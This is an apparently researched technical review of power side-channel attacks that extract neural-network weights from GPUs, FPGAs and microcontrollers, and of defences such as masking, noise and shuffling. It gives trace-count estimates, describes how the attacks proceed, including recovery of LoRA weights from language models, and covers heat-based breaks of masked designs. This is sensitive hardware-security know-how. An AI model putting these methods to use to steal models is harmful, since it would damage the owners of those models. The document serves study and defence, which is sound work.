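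Totals usually grow as the chip adds more products, so the last weights in a long sum are the hardest to recover. Qaiss and colleagues found that a weight and its nearest neighbour give the same rounded product for about 25% of inputs. For the second weight in a sum, they give the same total for about half of inputs, and this proportion approaches 100% for later weights.

Exact recovery takes many traces even without noise, because two neighbouring weights may give different totals for very few inputs. If the totals differ for only one input in 10,000, a set of 10,000 traces has a 37% chance of containing no input that distinguishes the weights. With 100,000 traces, the chance is below 0.01%.

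Noise makes these near-ties much harder to resolve. Suppose the predictions for two guesses differ by a single bit flip in one trace out of 10,000. The Hamming distance between random 16-bit values has a variance of 4, so the correlation $c$ between the two sets of predictions is about 0.9999875. Telling the guesses apart takes about $1/(1-c)$, or 80,000, times as many traces as ruling out an unrelated guess. At the noise level of the BarraCUDA measurements, that would be about 400 billion traces, or more than 500 years of recording at BarraCUDA's rate of two million a day.

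### Weights with the wrong sign

A floating-point number stores its sign in a separate bit. If an attacker gets the sign of every weight in a sum wrong, every partial sum has the wrong sign but is otherwise correct. The Hamming distance between successive partial sums then stays the same, because the sign bit is wrong in both.

Only the first step of the sum, when the register changes from zero to the first product, can reveal whether a guess has the wrong sign. If the inputs vary in sign, so does the product's sign bit, and the right guess predicts it better. If the inputs are never negative, the sign bit is the same in every run, and a constant difference does not affect the correlation. Inputs of exactly zero make a weight and its negative only slightly easier to tell apart. In the simulations, the predictions from the two still had a correlation above 0.998.

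ReLU never outputs a negative number, so this is common. In the eight-layer network it affected only the final layer, because a rescaling step called batch normalisation follows ReLU in the other layers and makes some values negative. VGG-11 and the 21-layer ResNet-18 apply batch normalisation before ReLU, so the problem affects all their deeper layers.

An attacker can easily correct a wrong sign. In the final layer, it makes the copy consistently misclassify one category, so a few labelled photos per category are enough to find it. In deeper layers, it corrupts the inputs the attacker calculates for the next layer, and the correlations there drop noticeably. Qaiss and colleagues used both checks successfully, although noise would make the drop in correlation harder to see.

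The size of the first weight in each sum is similarly ambiguous, because doubling the weight changes only the exponent of the product, which usually changes the Hamming weight by 0 or 1. The attack in *Guess My Weight* had the same trouble ruling out fractions of the true weight, such as a half or a quarter.

### Why a copy with wrong weights can still work

In integer sums, one wrong weight spoils the predictions for all later weights, but in 16-bit floating-point sums a small error usually disappears. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in a filter by the smallest possible amount and compared the later partial sums with the original ones. Within a few steps, more than 80% were identical, because rounding had removed the difference. ReLU removes more errors by turning both the correct negative number and a slightly wrong one into zero.

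The same effect prevents attackers from correcting small errors the way Li, Tiwari and Orshansky did on an FPGA, by testing a weight together with later ones. That method works only if a wrong guess makes the later predictions worse.

But attackers who only want a working copy don't need to correct these errors. This goal, functional extraction, took far fewer traces than exact extraction:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Traces for an equally accurate copy |
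|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

These counts are for an attacker who sees Hamming distances. With Hamming weights, the small network took 20,000 traces instead of 5,000.

A copy can match the original's accuracy and still give different answers. Two networks that are each right on 84.45% of photos could disagree on up to 31% of them if they made their mistakes on different ones. Qaiss and colleagues also found evidence of similarity by using the copies to design adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network misclassify them. Examples designed on the copy from 5,000 traces misled the original about as often as examples designed on the original itself. Examples designed on an ordinary network trained on the same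 kind of photos misled it less often.

### Does the count grow exponentially with depth?

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of layers, but in VGG-11 the growth must slow down in the later layers, at least for an attacker who accepts approximate weights. The early counts do look exponential, with 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. If the count had kept doubling, the eleventh layer would have needed about 256,000 traces, but the whole network took only 20,000.

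The comparison between networks is also inconclusive, because it has only two measured counts and one lower bound. An exponential curve through the first two networks predicts about 2 million traces for ResNet-18. A power law in the number of layers, fitted to the same two networks, predicts about 330,000. Both predictions are consistent with the failure at 200,000 traces, but the two curves differ greatly for a language model with 100 layers. The results do show that depth matters more than size, because ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but needs more than ten times as many traces.

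The attack on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 hours on a GPU, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. Qaiss and colleagues considered a larger attempt too expensive. But if the cost is proportional to the number of traces, 2 million traces would cost about $50,000, a small amount compared with the price of training a valuable model. So computing costs alone would not protect a network of this size from an attacker with perfect measurements.

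### What noise does to the attack

The researchers then added random noise to the simulated measurements of the eight-layer network, on a scale where one flipped bit adds 1 to the measurement. With a noise standard deviation of 4, extracting a working copy took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With 8, it took about 400,000, and with 16, 800,000 traces were not enough.

Qaiss and colleagues also describe this growth as exponential, but their results don't establish it. For a weak signal, doubling the standard deviation of the noise normally quadruples the number of traces needed. In their measurements, the number only doubled when the standard deviation rose from 4 to 8, and it more than doubled, by an unknown amount, from 8 to 16. These approximate counts fit a quadratic increase about as well as an exponential one.

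The difference matters for real chips, where the noise is much stronger. The researchers estimated the standard deviation in the BarraCUDA measurements at 850. If the number of traces needed rises with the square of the noise, a working copy of the eight-layer network would take about 4.5 billion traces, or six years at BarraCUDA's rate. If the number doubles whenever the standard deviation rises by 4, the attack would be impossible. Extrapolating from a standard deviation of 8 to 850 is very uncertain in either case.

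An experiment at the realistic noise level is more informative. In the simulation matched to BarraCUDA, the researchers used random weights and gave the attacker the true values of all earlier weights. They then attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0 using realistic photos as inputs, and calculated each prediction from the weights they had recovered instead of the true values. Both experiments used 12.24 million traces.

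| Weights recovered exactly | Random weights, true earlier values | Trained weights, recovered earlier values |
|---|---|---|
| First layer (864 weights) | 85.76% | 33.9% |
| Second layer (288 weights) | 76.39% | 1.74% |

The last figure is five weights out of 288. The researchers changed several conditions at once, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the trained weights and how much from errors in earlier weights. The percentages also don't show how close the wrong weights were to the true values, which matters for a working copy. But an attacker who recovers a third of the first layer and almost none of the second can't calculate reliable inputs for the third layer.

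### What a better attack might change

The simulation gives the attacker ideal measurements but only one method of analysis, which tests one weight at a time against one moment of the trace. Its failures therefore don't set a minimum number of traces for every attack. The Hamming distance between two 16-bit values has 17 possible results, so one noise-free reading carries at most about 4.1 bits. By that measure alone, four traces could be enough to identify a 16-bit weight. Low variety and rounding raise this number, but nobody has calculated how many traces a better method would need for ResNet-18, where 200,000 were not enough in the simulation.

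One obvious improvement is to combine several moments of the same trace, as *Kraken* does. Qaiss and colleagues selected the best position in the image for each weight but didn't combine positions. The eight-layer network uses each weight at about 1,024 positions in its first two layers and 64 in its fifth and sixth. If every position were equally informative and had independent noise, combining them would reduce the number of traces by at most those factors. Combining positions wouldn't help with the two fully connected layers, which use each weight once per image and contain almost half of the network's weights.

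The format of the running total could matter even more. In Llama 3.2 1B, the language model that Horvath and colleagues attacked in *Kraken*, the GPU multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in a 32-bit format. The weights have only 8 significant bits, so each product fits into the total's 24 significant bits without rounding. The additions also round far less than in a 16-bit sum, so rounding would protect the weights much less. Networks with 8-bit integer weights usually add their products without any rounding. Qaiss and colleagues acknowledge that integer networks may be easier to attack but didn't test them.

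All three networks in the simulations sort photos into ten classes. A language model chooses among many thousands of words, so its deep layers may keep more variety. But large language models also have many more layers. GPT-3 has 96, and Qaiss and colleagues think their methods are unlikely to work on models of that size.

### Stealing some layers and training the rest

An attacker who can't recover the deep layers can still use the early ones. The attacker can tell where recovery fails because the best guess for each weight no longer clearly beats the other guesses. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers before that point, gave the remaining layers new random weights and trained the network on up to 50,000 labelled photos.

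For all three networks, recovering more layers substantially reduced the number of photos needed to train a copy to within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. Adversarial examples designed on these copies also misled the original more often. The attack is easiest to justify when labelled data are scarce, as with medical images. But the comparison was with training from scratch, and a real attacker could start from a public network that already has useful early layers. Stealing layers would be worthwhile only if they were better than the public ones.

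The approach also depends on recovering at least the early layers accurately. At the noise level of the BarraCUDA measurements, 12.24 million traces weren't enough for that.

### Small additions to public models

Developers who adapt a public language model with LoRA train only a small addition to its weights. For a matrix of public weights $W$, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $A$ has few rows and $B$ has few columns. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If $A$ has eight rows and $B$ eight columns, they contain 65,536 together, or 0.4% as many. At BarraCUDA's rate of six minutes per weight, one machine would need about nine months to recover them, compared with 191 years for the full matrix.

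In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues suggest LoRA weights as a more practical target than a whole language model, but they didn't recover any. An attacker would still have to work through the layers in order, because each layer's inputs depend on the LoRA additions in earlier layers. Knowing the base model's public weights exactly would make those inputs easier to calculate.

Developers can also add $BA$ to $W$ before they install the model, so the chip never processes the small matrices separately. Recovering 65,472 weights of $W'$ would then be enough for the attacker to calculate the rest, because eight suitable rows and eight suitable columns of $W' - W$ determine all its other entries. Rounding the adapted weights to 16 bits makes this calculation less accurate.

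Small errors are a greater problem when attacking a fine-tuned version of a public model than when attacking an unknown model. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so the attacker learns nothing new from a recovered weight that is off by a similar amount. An approximate copy of the fine-tuned model may be no better than the public model, which the attacker already has.

### Combining measurements with queries

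Instead of measuring weights, an attacker can also look for the inputs at which a neuron switches on. A ReLU neuron outputs zero while its weighted sum is negative. Suppose the sum is $2x + 4y - 8$, and the attacker finds that the neuron switches at the points (4, 0) and (0, 2). The only line through both points is $x + 2y - 4 = 0$, whose coefficients are the neuron's weights and bias, all divided by 2. The attacker can compensate for the missing factor in the next layer, but still has to learn on which side of the line the neuron is active.

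Attackers without physical access have to find these points from the network's answers alone, which is difficult if the network returns only its top answer. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) questions whether the number of queries stays manageable as networks get deeper. *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a new attack of this type on image-recognition networks.

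Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, use electromagnetic traces to detect directly whether a neuron is on. The ReLU code on their target, a microcontroller, copies the sign bit of the neuron's sum into all 32 bits of a register. The register then holds 32 ones for a negative sum and 32 zeros for a positive one, a much larger difference than a single weight causes. Sorting the traces into two groups, without any profiling, identified the neuron's state correctly from a single trace in 85.9% of cases.

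To find a switching point, the attacker starts with one input for which the neuron is on and one for which it is off. Testing the input halfway between them shows which half contains the switching point, and repeating this about 40 times locates it precisely. The attacker finds one point for each of the neuron's weights, solves the resulting equations, and moves on to the next neuron. The attacker needs only one sign guess for a whole layer, because a wrong sign makes the next layer's equations inconsistent.

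The table shows the results for three networks. The last column assumes 13 traces per query, enough for a majority vote to identify the neuron's state correctly 99.9% of the time.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Same answer as the original | Traces at 13 per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 64-bit | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% | 1 billion |
| Fully connected, 32-bit | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% | 870 million |
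| Shortened MobileNet, 32-bit | 5,234 | 400,000 | 88.4% | 5.2 million |

Here each query depends on the result of the previous one, so the attacker can't reuse one set of traces for every weight. Such reuse makes correlation attacks attractive for large models. The largest network took about 39 queries per parameter, so a network with a billion parameters would take about 40 billion at the same rate.

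The extraction results also assume that the attacker always identifies the neuron's state correctly. With the real accuracy of 85.9%, only 0.2% of the switching points would be right, because a single mistake in 40 steps makes a point wrong. With 13 traces per query, 96.1% would be right, but a neuron with 3,072 inputs would still have about 120 wrong points among its equations. Coqueret and colleagues suggest solving the equations repeatedly with different subsets of points to exclude the wrong ones, but haven't tested this.

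Errors also behave differently than in the simulations by Qaiss and colleagues. A correlation attack chooses each weight from a fixed list, so a small disturbance often leaves the choice unchanged. Solving equations for the weights involves no such list, so every small error in one layer makes the inputs to the next slightly wrong. In the shortened MobileNet, the largest weight error grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last layer with a ReLU.

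The final layer has no ReLU, so the attacker has to train a replacement from the network's answers. This replacement caused most of the copy's disagreement with the original. When Coqueret and colleagues combined the recovered layers of the MobileNet with its true final layer, the copy gave the same answer as the original for 99.56% of photos, compared with 88.4% with the replacement.

The microcontroller processes one neuron at a time, while a GPU or TPU applies ReLU to many at once. An attacker would have to separate the neurons' signals to learn the state of a single neuron, and Coqueret and colleagues didn't try this on an accelerator.

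## Masking: splitting secrets into random shares

Correlation attacks work because an attacker who guesses a weight correctly can predict the partial sum. Masking prevents this prediction by splitting each protected value into random parts, called shares. The chip computes on each share separately and combines the results only at the end, so the registers hold random numbers but the final answer is still correct.

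### A weighted sum in two shares

Suppose a chip multiplies the inputs 3 and 6 by the weights 5 and 7 and adds the products to get 57. It uses eight-bit arithmetic, so after 255 it starts again at 0. To mask an input, the chip draws a random number as the first share and subtracts it from the input to get the second. If the random number for the first input is 200, the second share is 3 − 200 = −197, which the chip stores as 59. It then calculates the weighted sum once for each set of shares.

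| Value | First share | Second share | Both shares added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 200 | 59 | 3 |
| Second input | 77 | 185 | 6 |
| Partial sum after the first weight (5) | 232 | 39 | 15 |
| Partial sum after the second weight (7) | 3 | 54 | 57 |

The first share is a random number, so it reveals nothing about the input. The second share alone reveals nothing either. For any input, the 256 possible random numbers give 256 different second shares, so every value from 0 to 255 is equally likely. Multiplying by the weight, 5, only reorders these values, so each share of the partial sum is also uniformly random. An attacker who knows that the input is 3 and correctly guesses the weight predicts 15, but the registers hold only the shares. Neither share correlates with the prediction, however many traces the attacker records.

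Even weights would spoil this example. A multiple of 4 always ends in two zero bits, so with a weight of 4 each share of the first product has three 1 bits on average instead of four. The average power would then reveal something about the weight without any knowledge of the random numbers. The problem doesn't arise if every weight is +1 or −1, but a design with larger weights has to split them too. If the input $x$ and the weight $w$ each have two shares, the chip needs four partial products:

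$$(x_1 + x_2)(w_1 + w_2) = x_1w_1 + x_1w_2 + x_2w_1 + x_2w_2$$

Multiplying two masked values also requires fresh random numbers to add the products of their shares safely, because adding the products directly would recombine the shares. With three shares per value there are nine products, and with four there are 16.

### Why the attacker has to combine the shares

The relation between the shares encodes the secret. To split a secret bit $s$, masking draws a random bit $m$ and uses $m$ and $s \oplus m$ as the two shares, where $\oplus$ is XOR. The shares are equal if $s$ is 0 and different if $s$ is 1, but each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If a 1 adds one unit of power, the reading for each share averages 0.5 whether $s$ is 0 or 1.

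An attacker can still find $s$ by subtracting 0.5 from each reading and multiplying the two results. Without noise, the product is 0.25 when the shares are equal and −0.25 when they differ. The average product over many traces therefore reveals $s$.

This also multiplies the noise. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 10, its variance is 100, and the product of the two noise terms has a variance of 10,000. The SNR of the unmasked bit is 0.25/100, or 0.0025. The SNR of the product is 0.0625/10,000, or 0.00000625, which is 0.0025 squared. By Mangard's estimate, the attack needs about 11,000 traces without masking and 4.5 million with it.

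An attacker who faces $k$ shares has to combine $k$ readings, so for a weak signal the trace count is

$$N \approx \frac{c}{SNR^{\,k}}$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the chip and the size of the value. Doubling the noise variance doubles the count for an unprotected chip, quadruples it with two shares and multiplies it by eight with three. The table uses $c = 28$, as in Mangard's estimate.

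| Shares | Traces at a correlation of 0.01 | Traces at a correlation of 0.005 | Partial products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 280,000 | 1.1 million | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 billion | 45 billion | 4 |
| 3 | 28 trillion | 1,800 trillion | 9 |

Collecting 2.8 billion traces at BarraCUDA's rate would take almost four years. An 8-bit value with XOR shares would actually require about eight times as many traces, because the product of two Hamming weights correlates less strongly with the secret than the product of two bits does.

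A design with two shares is called first-order secure, and an attack that combines both shares is called a second-order attack. If the chip processes both shares at once, the attacker doesn't have to find two separate moments in the trace. The power then depends on the sum of the shares, and the square of a sum contains the product: $(a+b)^2 = a^2 + 2ab + b^2$. It is therefore enough to subtract the average from each reading and square the result.

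Masking only amplifies existing noise, so it does little for a chip that has almost none. If an attacker could read the Hamming weights of two XOR shares perfectly, a single trace would reveal one bit of information about the secret, because the total number of 1 bits in the shares is even exactly when the secret has an even number of 1 bits. Masking modulo a prime number avoids this simple relation and protects better at low noise. *Connecting Leakage-Resilient Secret Sharing to Practice* (Faust, Masure and colleagues, 2024) studies how that protection scales and what happens when the shares influence each other physically.

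### What the proofs guarantee

The rule above describes one kind of attack. In 2015, Duc, Faust and Standaert conjectured a limit for every attack, which an evaluator could calculate by measuring how much information each share leaks and multiplying the results. Masure, Rioul and Standaert (2022) came close to proving it in *A Nearly Tight Proof of Duc et al.'s Conjectured Security Bound*. Their result applies to attackers who don't adapt their inputs to earlier measurements. Leaving out constants, it has the form

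$$N \gtrsim \frac{n}{I_1 \cdot I_2 \cdots I_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of secret bits and $I_i$ is the information, in bits, that one trace gives about share $i$.

At an SNR of 0.01, the minimum for an 8-bit value rises from about 1,100 traces without masking to 155,000 with two shares and 22 million with three. The bound proved in 2022 was lower by a factor equal to the number of values a share can take, 256 for a byte. For two shares, it guaranteed only about 600 traces, fewer than the minimum for an unmasked chip. *Removing the Field Size Loss from Duc et al.'s Conjectured Bound* (Béguinot, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) eliminated this factor for XOR shares and for addition modulo a power of two, the two kinds of masking accelerators use.

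The guarantee is only useful if each share leaks little, which requires noise. It also assumes that the shares leak independently, so that no single reading depends on two of them. And it covers an attack on the shares of one stored value, whereas a neural network computes with millions of masked values. Proofs for whole computations exist, but they require noise that grows with the number of possible values. Béguinot, Brian and Masure (2026), who try to avoid this requirement in *Bypassing the Random-Probing Model in Masking Security Proofs*, call it "often prohibitive". The proofs would require more noise for a 15-bit partial sum, which has 32,768 possible values, than for an AES byte, which has 256.

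The lower bound for masking also applies to attacks based on machine learning, as long as its assumptions hold. A trained network may find the best way to combine the shares by itself, which saves the attacker work. In *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks*, Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023) argue that these attacks make masking ineffective because they use higher statistical moments, such as the variance of the readings, but using higher moments is another way of combining shares. The attack they want to prevent also recovers a model's architecture, which masking doesn't hide.

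### How glitches and coupling bring shares together

In a real circuit, signals don't all arrive at the same time, and a gate may briefly produce a wrong output, called a glitch. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020), in *BoMaNet*, explain how this can undo masking. To multiply two masked bits $a$ and $b$, their circuit has to add four partial products with XOR. It starts from a random bit $r$, so that every intermediate result is random. If $r$ arrives late, however, one gate briefly computes

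$$a_0b_0 \oplus a_0b_1 = a_0(b_0 \oplus b_1) = a_0 b$$

This output is 0 in every run if the secret bit $b$ is 0, and 1 in half of the runs if $b$ is 1. The average power at that moment therefore depends on the secret, so an attacker no longer needs to combine measurements of the separate shares.

One remedy is to place registers in front of the gates to hold back each signal until all have arrived. A stricter method, called threshold implementation, splits each bit into three shares and builds the circuit in three parts, each of which receives only two of the shares. The signals can then arrive in any order without exposing the secret, but the third share and the extra gates take up space.

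Neither method prevents coupling, where activity in one part of the chip changes the power consumption of another. Circuits that work on different shares use the same power supply, so when one draws more current, the voltage at the other changes slightly. The power reading for one share then depends slightly on the other share, which violates the assumption that shares leak independently, even if the logic is perfect.

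Masked software has a similar problem. If the second of two XOR shares overwrites the first in a register, the number of bits that flip is the Hamming weight of the secret. A careful programmer can avoid this on a simple chip, but many fast processors reorder instructions at run time. In *Masking Out of Order*, Desmet, Kundu and Verbauwhede (2026) point out that modern processors violate the models behind masking proofs, and report leaks measured on such processors.

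### What makes neural networks hard to mask

A neural network mostly computes weighted sums, which are easy to mask when the weights are +1 or −1. The chip adds up each set of shares as usual and never has to combine the sets. This takes about twice as long or needs a second adder.

Activation functions and comparisons are much harder to mask. To decide whether a neuron switches on, the chip has to compute the sign of the total, which neither share reveals on its own. The sign is the top bit of the total and depends on the carries from all the lower bits, so the chip has to compute those carries without ever adding the shares directly. *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) does this with a chain of 19 small lookup tables, each using a new random bit.

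Sums are easiest to compute on shares that add up to the value, and comparisons on shares that XOR to it, so a masked network has to convert between the two in every layer. Ciphers that mix the two kinds of operation have the same problem. Assael and Elbaz-Vincent note in *Provably Secure and Area-Efficient Modular Addition over Boolean Shares* that each kind is efficient to mask separately, but that protecting interleaved operations is much less efficient.

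Floating-point numbers cause a more basic problem, because no random number hides them uniformly. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and masks the value 1.23 by adding 4,560. The result, 4,561.23, rounds to 4,560, and subtracting the random number leaves 0 instead of 1.23. A small random number would preserve the value but reveal its approximate size. For example, if the random number is between −5 and 5 and the value is 100, the share is between 95 and 105. Masked designs therefore use integers, while GPUs often run networks with floating-point weights.

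Shares made from ordinary integers also leak information if the subtraction doesn't wrap around. Dubey and colleagues subtract a random number between 0 and 255 from each pixel of an image. The resulting share is zero or more in 79% of cases for a pixel of 200 but only 20% for a pixel of 50, so its sign reveals something about the pixel. The attacker already knows the pixel, but multiplying the share by a weight of −1 reverses its sign, so the sign of the product also reveals something about the weight.

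An owner can't easily add masking to a chip already on the market. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) explain that Google's Edge TPU accepts only its built-in operations on 8-bit numbers, with no custom instructions or conditional steps. The chip lacks the special logic that masking needs for activation functions. The team instead protected it by training several versions of each layer and choosing among them at random, which adds noise but doesn't split the weights into shares.

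### Masked accelerators and their costs

The researchers behind these designs built the first three on FPGAs and the last as a chip. All four work with small networks.

| Design | Running time | Circuit area | Traces in which first-order tests found no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet (2020) | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | 100,000 |
| BoMaNet (2020) | 1.035 times | 5.9 times | 2 million |
| ModuloNET (2022) | Almost unchanged | 3.6 times | 2 million |
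| Threshold implementation chip (2022) | 1.4 times | 1.64 times | 2 million |

*MaskedNet* protects a network that recognises handwritten digits using three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, with every weight either +1 or −1. An attack succeeded with 200 traces when the random numbers were switched off. The same attack failed with 100,000 traces when they were on, but a second-order attack, which Dubey and colleagues ran to check their measurements, succeeded with about 3,700. Their circuit hides the sign bit with gates designed to draw the same power for every value, but this protection failed after about 40,000 traces.

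An attacker needs only about 18 times as many traces as without masking. The rule predicts this for a quiet chip. An attack that takes 200 traces corresponds to an SNR of about 0.15, and squaring that SNR gives a predicted count of roughly 1,300, within a factor of three of the measured count. The researchers point out that a real device would be noisier than their test board. The 100,000-trace test is also weaker than it appears, because the paper's first attack on the weights of the original, unmasked design took about 45,000 traces. For that target, the test used little more than twice as many traces as the attack needed without masking.

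*BoMaNet* masks every operation, including the sign, by breaking all arithmetic into XOR and AND gates. A masked 20-bit addition then takes 100 clock cycles. Each addition in a sum cannot start until the previous one finishes, so one sum of 784 inputs would take about 79,000 cycles instead of 784. Dubey and colleagues avoid the delay by working on 101 neurons in turn, which keeps the adder busy but requires the chip to store 101 partial sums. This storage accounts for almost two thirds of the additional area.

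The 3.5% increase in running time is relative to a very slow design with a single adder. An unmasked network takes about 2.85 million cycles per image on that design, compared with 3,192 on the parallel design in *MaskedNet*. No one has shown that the BoMaNet method would have an acceptable overhead on a chip with thousands of adders.

The researchers tested for leakage with Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which checks whether traces with fixed inputs differ from traces with random inputs. The two million traces took a week to record and filled 28 terabytes. A second-order test on one million traces found no leakage, and a longer test was impractical. They then tested 32 copies of a single masked AND gate and found clear second-order leakage with 500,000 traces. The full design presumably leaks in the same way, but nobody knows how many traces an attack on it would take.

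*ModuloNET* changes the network to suit the masking. Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) made every sum wrap around at 32,768, so that ordinary addition produces uniformly random shares. Negative totals end up in the upper half of the range, and the activation function checks which half a total is in. The range must be large enough that the totals don't overlap. The network misclassified 36% of digits with 8,192 values, but only 1.2% with 32,768. ModuloNET's accuracy was 0.27 percentage points lower on digits and 0.77 points lower on small colour photos than that of an ordinary network with one-bit weights.

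This design uses 15 random bits to add two masked numbers, while *BoMaNet* uses 45 for numbers of the same size. The researchers tested a smaller network, with 64 neurons per hidden layer, at a clock speed of only 1.5 MHz. They also tested a short section of the computation with ten million traces and found no first-order leakage. They did not consider attackers who profile the device.

The fourth design uses threshold implementation and multi-bit weights, which make it closer to a commercial accelerator than the others. *Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (Maji, 2022) reports that the unprotected multiply-and-add unit failed the TVLA test after about 1,200 traces, while the masked one passed with two million. Masking raised the energy per operation from 2.1 to 11.5 picojoules, a factor of 5.5. In a data centre, where electricity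 is a major cost, this is a bigger obstacle than the added area. The reported increase in area is hard to compare with those of the other designs because it includes the memory, which masking enlarges less than the logic.

The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues also lists a masked accelerator for fixed-point numbers. No one appears to have published a masked accelerator for a large language model.

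### An attack on ModuloNET with heat

Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues tested the independence assumption in *Bake It Till You Make It* (2024). The original design files weren't available, so they rebuilt ModuloNET from its description. Their first version leaked because it added random bits to certain shares after reading them from memory instead of before storing them. After correcting this, they found no first-order leakage in two million traces.

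They then raised the chip's temperature from 42 °C to 73 °C by repeatedly writing alternating patterns of zeros and ones into the memory that holds the input images. An attacker who can submit images could do the same without opening the device. Heat changes the circuits' delays by a few picoseconds, and the shares start to influence each other's power consumption. The table shows how many traces the attacks on two layers needed.

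| Attack | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Masks off | 230,000 | 70,000 |
| Masks on, first-order | Failed with 1 million | Failed with 500,000 |
| Masks on, second-order | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Masks on, first-order, heated by the inputs | 880,000 | 200,000 |
| Masks on, first-order, in a heated chamber | 70,000 | 110,000 |

Heat broke the first-order protection, but heating the device through its inputs didn't reduce the attacker's total effort, because combining the shares at normal temperature took no more traces. Only the heated chamber reduced that effort, and it costs more than $10,000 and requires physical possession of the device.

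If a second-order attack succeeds with 200,000 traces, the SNR of each share should be about 0.012, and an attack should recover an unmasked chip's weights after roughly 2,400 traces. The attack with masks off took up to 100 times as many, so it was probably far from optimal. The table is therefore good evidence that heat makes the shares dependent, but not a reliable measure of how much masking helps.

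### Reusing a weight and refreshing the masks

A filter reuses its weights across the image, so one trace contains many observations of each weight, whereas an AES encryption uses each key byte only a few times. How much this weakens masking depends on whether the chip draws new random numbers for every use.

Suppose each weight is split into two shares and the attacker knows the inputs. If the chip splits the weight afresh at each of 1,024 positions, each position gives one independent combined reading, and the attack needs 1,024 times fewer traces. If the chip keeps the same two shares for the whole image, the attacker can gather 1,024 readings of each share before combining them. This reduces the noise of both shares, and because the two noises multiply, the attack needs about a million times fewer traces.

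The table applies this to the noise that Qaiss and colleagues estimated for the Jetson Nano, where the SNR is about 0.0000055. The calculation assumes that all positions are equally informative and have independent noise.

| Protection | Traces if each weight is used once | Traces if each weight is used 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 million | 5,000 |
| Two shares, new for every use | 900 billion | 900 million |
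| Two shares, kept for the whole image | 900 billion | 900,000 |

Masking could therefore protect a noisy GPU extremely well in principle, but reusing the same shares for a whole image would lose almost all of the benefit. Even with new shares for every use, the attack would take about 15 months at BarraCUDA's rate instead of more than a thousand years. An owner who plans for a number of traces has to account for the number of uses per run.

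The same reasoning applies to inputs. Because a layer multiplies each input by many different weights, an attacker may collect enough readings of each share of the input from one run to work out both shares. Attacks that combine many moments of one trace in this way are called horizontal attacks. According to *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, the chip described by Maji also protects its inputs against them.

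Creating new shares requires random bits, and a network needs many of them. Splitting a 16-bit weight once per image takes 16 random bits, but splitting it afresh at 1,024 positions takes 16,384. ModuloNET uses 96 random bits per clock cycle for all its masked operations, more than the 73 in BoMaNet, because converting between the two kinds of shares offsets much of what it saves on additions. At that rate, classifying one 784-byte image takes about 35 megabytes of random data.

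The random number generators need space and must be secure, since an attacker who can predict the random numbers can remove the masks. In BoMaNet they account for 14% of the additional logic and 20% of the additional registers, but that design has only one adder. A chip with 65,536 multiply-and-add units that each needed 15 new bits per cycle would require almost a million random bits per cycle. Designers could reduce this by sharing random numbers between units, but that gives an attacker several readings of the same share at once.

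## Noise, shuffling, shielding and limits on the use of a secret

Masking changes the numbers a chip processes. Hiding leaves them unchanged but makes their signal harder to find, which raises the number of traces an attack needs without making the attack impossible. The chip's owner can also limit how many traces an attacker can collect, by replacing the secret or restricting access to the chip. The secret is safe if this limit is far below the number of traces the attack needs.

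### Added noise

A noise generator is a circuit that switches at random while the chip works. When the signal is weak, the number of traces an attack needs rises in proportion to the noise variance, so a generator helps less on a chip that is already noisy. For example, if a small chip's noise has a standard deviation of 10, on a scale where one flipped bit adds 1, its variance is 100. A 16-bit register that receives random values adds 4 to the variance, so 75 of them would quadruple the number of traces. On the Jetson Nano, where the standard deviation was about 850, doubling the number of traces would take about 180,000 registers.

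Real noise generators often use ring oscillators, small loops of gates that switch constantly and draw more current than a register. Yan and colleagues cite an FPGA defence that used them to smooth out voltage changes. The defence raised the number of traces needed to recover an AES key 167-fold, to about 300,000, but doubled the FPGA area and increased power consumption by 50%.

### Spreading an operation over time

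Correlation attacks compare the same moment in every trace. Unstable clocks, random delays and shuffling all disrupt this by moving the targeted operation around.

Suppose an operation is equally likely to happen at any of $p$ moments. It then occurs at a given moment in only $1/p$ of the traces, so the correlation falls by a factor of $p$ and the attack needs $p^2$ times as many traces. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) gives the same $p^2$ factor for shuffled neural networks.

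An attacker can partly offset shuffling over $p$ moments by adding up the readings from all of them. The sum always includes the target but also the noise of all $p$ readings, so the attack needs only $p$ times as many traces as it would without shuffling. An attacker who can tell where the operation happened in each trace can realign the traces and needs no more than without shuffling.

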